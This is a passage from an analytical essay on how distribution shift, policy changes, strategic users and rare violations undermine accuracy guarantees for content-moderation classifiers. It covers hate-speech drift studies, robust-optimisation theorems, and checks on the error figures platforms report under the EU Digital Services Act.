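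An engineer therefore needs to know something about the shift before choosing the radius. Measuring the shift directly is hard, because in 100 dimensions even two samples of a million posts from the same distribution can be far apart. Li and colleagues also study robust satisficing, which doesn't need a radius. The engineer sets an acceptable loss on the training data, and training finds the classifier whose loss rises above that level most slowly as the distribution moves away from that data. In their analysis, the ball is better when the engineer knows the size of the shift but not its direction, and satisficing can be better when the engineer knows the direction but greatly underestimates the size. They apply the methods to inventory planning, where demand may rise by an unknown amount, and do not test moderation.

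Many earlier guarantees cannot cover a lasting shift, because their radius must shrink as the sample grows and so compensates only for sampling error. If the radius shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$, it falls from 0.01 with 10,000 posts to 0.001 with a million, while a shift of 0.1 stays the same size.

The theorem of Azizian and colleagues allows a fixed radius. If the radius is $\eta$ and sampling error accounts for $\eta_n$ of it, the worst-case loss is an upper bound on the loss under every $Q$ with $W_2^2(P,Q)\le\eta(\eta-\eta_n)$. The cost in their distance is half the squared movement, so $\eta=0.2$ and $\eta_n=0.05$ cover root-mean-square movements of up to about 0.24.

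Another approach is to update the ball as posts arrive. Chen, Fattahi and Shafiee (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Online Learning*, keep the radius fixed and re-centre the ball on all the data seen so far. Their convergence proof still assumes that every observation comes from one distribution. On a platform whose traffic changes, the centre would also lag behind current traffic, because a post from two years ago counts as much as one from today.

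### Measured drift in hate speech and toxicity

Studies of hate-speech classifiers have consistently found sharp drops in performance on posts written long before or after the training data, according to the review in *HALTT* (2026), which introduces a historical lexicon of hateful terms. More recent experiments suggest that some of the apparent decline is caused by something other than the time gap.

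*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models and moderation services on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. It used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. For most models, the score on hateful posts fell over the period. GPT-4o, the best model overall, fell from 0.76 to 0.60.

However, F1 also falls when hateful posts become rarer, even if the classifier works as well as before. Several models in the test flagged almost nothing, so their scores on harmless posts indicate that hateful posts made up about half of the sample in 2017 and about 30% in 2022. Given these shares, GPT-4o caught about 80% of hateful posts in both years, while the share of harmless posts it wrongly flagged rose from about 30% to 36%. The drop in the share of hateful posts would by itself have lowered GPT-4o's F1 score to about 0.64.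 The 2017 sample seems to have contained only about 120 posts, so differences of a few points mean little.

New vocabulary caused errors more directly. Di Bonaventura and colleagues compared 341 pairs of sentences that were identical except that one used a recently coined expression. GPT-4o changed its decision on 9.4% of the pairs, and six of the 20 models changed theirs on more than 10%. Rankings on four standard hate-speech benchmarks did not predict how well models did on either test.

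Training only on recent posts may not solve the problem. *ParsHate* (2026) tested hate-speech detection on Persian tweets from 2013 to 2022 and found that models trained on all years together performed more consistently than models trained on other data. Models trained and tested within a single year did worse overall, probably because each year had too few examples.

Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, tested whether a small update can restore performance. Their system monitors several signs of drift, then retrains part of the model on 800 recent examples, mostly ones the model gets wrong or is unsure about. In the first test, they trained on earlier comments from Civil Comments, a collection from news sites, and tested on comments from 2017. In the second, they trained on the Jigsaw collection of toxic comments and tested on DynaHate, whose examples people wrote to fool classifiers.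 The second test measures a change of source and difficulty, not drift over time.

| Test | Update | Toxic recall | False alarms among harmless posts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | None | 84.5% | 21.5% | 81.5% |
| Civil Comments | Selected examples | 87.8% | 21.1% | 83.3% |
| DynaHate | None | 71.1% | 63% | 55.7% |
| DynaHate | Selected examples | 85.2% | 71% | 60.1% |

The false-alarm rates can be calculated from the published accuracy and the share of missed toxic posts. On Civil Comments, the update improved results modestly, with slightly fewer false alarms. On DynaHate, recall rose from 0.71 to 0.85, but false alarms also increased, and the average F1 score over the two labels hardly changed. Part of the increase in recall probably comes from the decision threshold. Xin and colleagues set it separately for each model to reach a recall of 85%, using Jigsaw data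 for the original model and DynaHate data for the updated one.

They also report that selected examples worked better than a random balanced set, but their figures for the two methods don't seem comparable. Dividing the missed toxic posts, as a share of all posts, by the miss rate gives the share of test posts that were toxic. On Civil Comments, that share is 50% for the original model and for selected examples but 33% for random examples, although all three should have had the same test set.

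The monitoring results show how an average can hide a change. On Civil Comments, the overall difference in text was 0.08, well below the alarm threshold of 0.30, but attacks on people's identity had risen by 3.3 percentage points and the model missed more toxic comments. The monitor for missed comments needs labels, which a live platform would have only after human review.

### When the policy changes

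Suppose a classifier has an error rate of 1% under the old policy, and a new policy reverses the correct label of 4% of posts. Its error rate under the new policy is then between 3% and 5%. Even a perfect classifier for the old policy would have an error rate of 4% under the new one, so more training data with old labels would not remove the error.

A Wasserstein ball can contain the new distribution if changing a label has a finite transport cost $\kappa$ and the radius is at least $0.04\kappa$. But the adversary may change any labels or move any inputs within that radius, so training provides no information about which 4% of posts to treat differently.

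Such changes are common. Tech Policy Press' *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA* describes how platforms have loosened their rules on hate speech and misinformation. The Danish Ministry of Higher Education and Science's *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* cites an analysis by Digitalt Ansvar, which found that Instagram reduced moderation in the EU by 74% during 2025 after changing its policies and approach.

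A platform can measure the effect of a new policy before introducing it by having reviewers label the same posts again under the new rules. Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026) do this in *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* with a "golden set" of posts that specialists have labelled. Comparing the old and new labels shows how many posts change label in each direction, and the new labels then serve as the standard for testing both human reviewers and language models.

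Some systems are designed to adapt without retraining the classifier. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes one that decides from a library of past cases, so the platform updates the library when its policy changes. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) adds a layer that estimates from a classifier's internal activity how likely each decision is to conflict with the platform's policy. The layer corrects decisions that are probably wrong, and in the best case it caught 81% of the unsafe content the classifier had missed. The estimates also detected all ten simulated attack campaigns, each involving a category of harm absent from the layer's training data.

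### Users who respond to the classifier

Strategic classification is a branch of learning theory that assumes users alter their input when they gain more than they lose by doing so. It resembles robust optimisation but accounts for users' motives. We can compare the two using the earlier scam-score example, in which authors can change their score by up to 0.1 and the filter removes posts that score above 0.4.

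- The robust error is 47.5%, because it assumes that every post moves in whichever direction causes a mistake.
- If only the authors of violating posts reword them to avoid removal, the error is 42.5%.
- If all authors do so, the error is 37.5%, the same as for the best filter when nobody rewords anything. But the authors of allowed posts that score between 0.4 and 0.5, which are 5% of all posts, must now reword them to keep them online.

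Performative prediction covers the more general case in which the traffic depends on the classifier. Let $Q_w$ be the traffic that results from running a classifier with weights $w$, and suppose that changing the weights by one unit moves the traffic by at most $s$. If the platform replaces $w$ with $w'$, then

$$\mathbb E_{Q_{w'}}[L_{w'}]\ \le\ \mathbb E_{Q_w}[L_{w'}]+K\,s\,\|w'-w\|.$$

Engineers measure the first term on the right when they test the new classifier on posts collected under the old one. With $K=3$, $s=0.5$ and a change of 0.2 in the weights, the expected loss after release may be 0.3 higher than in the test. To include users' responses, engineers must therefore test again after release.

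Regular retraining does not always solve the problem. If evaders alternate between two spellings and engineers train only on last month's posts, each new filter may learn one spelling and forget the other. If the change in the weights shrinks by a fixed factor with each retraining, the process settles on a classifier that has the lowest error on the traffic it causes. Another classifier might still have a lower error on the traffic it would cause.

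Kominers and Shapiro (2026), in *Robust Content Moderation*, ask what a platform can achieve when both senders and receivers of content adapt. In their model, a sender transmits a signal, the moderator may block or change it, and a receiver decides how to act. Moderation is guaranteed to change what receivers do, whatever strategies people adopt, only if it removes the information from every signal that senders could use.

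Their example is a post with instructions for building a bomb. If a filter removes only correct instructions, the sender can list the steps in reverse order and the reader can put them back. Removing all instructions would prevent this, but if the same information is also useful for making a harmless fertiliser, readers lose that use too. This problem arises because the requirement concerns what readers can do with a post. A platform that only wants to keep hateful language off its site can remove that language, provided it can identify it.

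The theorem shows when evasion is possible, but not how many people will attempt it. Many senders may not bother to disguise their posts, and many readers may not decode disguised ones.

### False alarms when violating posts are rare

A classifier with stable error rates can still become less useful when the share of violating posts changes. If 0.1% of a million posts are violating, a classifier that detects 95% of violating posts and wrongly flags 1% of the others will flag 950 of the 1,000 violating posts and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Only about 9% of the flagged posts would be violating.

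If the false-alarm rate rises to 2%, the proportion of flagged posts that are violating falls below 5%. If instead the share of violating posts doubles to 0.2%, the proportion rises to about 16%, although the classifier has not changed. The false-alarm rate must be below 0.1% for at least half of the flagged posts to be violating at the original share. A guarantee that overall error is at most 1% does not ensure a false-alarm rate that low.

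Rarity also makes it harder to measure the share of violating posts. Tian and colleagues report that Pinterest replaced the majority vote of three human reviewers with language models for this task, which made labelling more than 30 times cheaper and ten times faster. A model with the error rates in our example would label 1.09% of posts as violating when the true share was 0.1%. Engineers can correct for known error rates, but if the model's false-alarm rate rose unnoticed from 1% to 1.1%, the corrected estimate would roughly double to 0.2%.

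Pinterest therefore tests its labelling model on the newest posts in the golden set to check whether changes in content have made the model less accurate. It also repeats the test on an old, fixed version of the set. A change in the results on this fixed set points to a technical fault, because neither the posts nor the model should have changed.

### What platforms report

Article 15 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires online services to report on their automated moderation, including "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" (quoted from the copy of the law in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*). Small companies are exempt unless they run a very large platform. According to the European Commission, services have had to publish these reports at least once a year since February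 2024.

Counts of removals and appeals cannot replace measurements of precision and recall. Davy reports in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that Meta's removals for nudity and sexual activity roughly doubled in one quarter of late 2024, to 66.6 million. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. This suggests that Meta wrongly removed more posts, but it does not show the precision of the removals, because many people never appeal. Davy argues that measuring precision and recall requires people to judge samples of posts. Davy expected basic reports under the DSA to omit these figures, but the Commission's template now includes both.

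The figures that platforms supplied for the second half of 2025, collected by Trujillo and colleagues, raise a further question about which posts the platforms tested. If all three figures come from one sample, they determine its share of violating posts:

$$\text{share}=\frac{1-\text{accuracy}}{(1-\text{recall})+\text{recall}\times(1-\text{precision})/\text{precision}} .$$

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating posts |
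|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 0.9900 | 0.9800 | 0.8700 | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 0.9200 | 0.9600 | 0.9300 | about 74% |
| Snapchat | 0.8400 | 0.9400 | 0.9500 | about 145% |
| TikTok | 0.9180 | 0.9760 | 0.9380 | about 96% |
| X | 0.9884 | 0.9980 | 0.9865 | about 75% |
| YouTube (user content) | 0.9892 | 0.8635 | 0.0015 | about 1% |

Snapchat's figures cannot all come from one sample, even allowing for rounding. The figures for TikTok, X and Pinterest imply samples made up mostly of violating posts, very unlike ordinary traffic. X's figures also imply a false-alarm rate of about 0.6%. If only 0.5% of live posts were violating and X's error rates stayed the same, its precision would be about 46% instead of 99.8%. The true precision may be higher, because the harmless posts in such a sample are probably harder to classify than most harmless posts.

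Trujillo and colleagues found other inconsistencies. YouTube reported about 30 million removals and other measures taken on its own initiative under its terms of service, but the EU's public database contains only 170,000 from YouTube. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube broke down their error rates by country instead of by language.

### Repeated audits

Audits on fresh samples could show how long a guarantee remains valid on a given platform. Each week, an auditor would randomly sample submitted posts before the filter acts. Reviewers would label them under the current policy without seeing the filter's decision, and engineers would compute a certificate for each post. With 10,000 independent posts a week, the margin for all 52 weekly estimates together is 1.9 percentage points at 95% confidence, compared with 1.2 points for a single week's estimate.

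To estimate recall, the audit would also have to sample likely violations more heavily. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system that samples this way, labels the posts with a language model, and produces daily estimates with confidence intervals. Auditors could use the same sampling method to select posts for human review.

To find out why a guarantee failed, reviewers could relabel the March sample under June's policy, which would isolate the effect of the new rules. Reporting recall and false alarms separately would keep a change in the share of violating posts from looking like a decline in the classifier. The platform could measure how users respond to a new filter by releasing it in some regions first and comparing the posts submitted there with those submitted elsewhere.

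Zornetta (2026) argues that transparency in platform governance must be reliable and independently verifiable, and notes that critics have long described platforms' reports as public relations. Outsiders would need to draw the sample for these audits, because a platform that chooses which posts to test can report 99.8% precision for a filter whose flags are wrong half the time.
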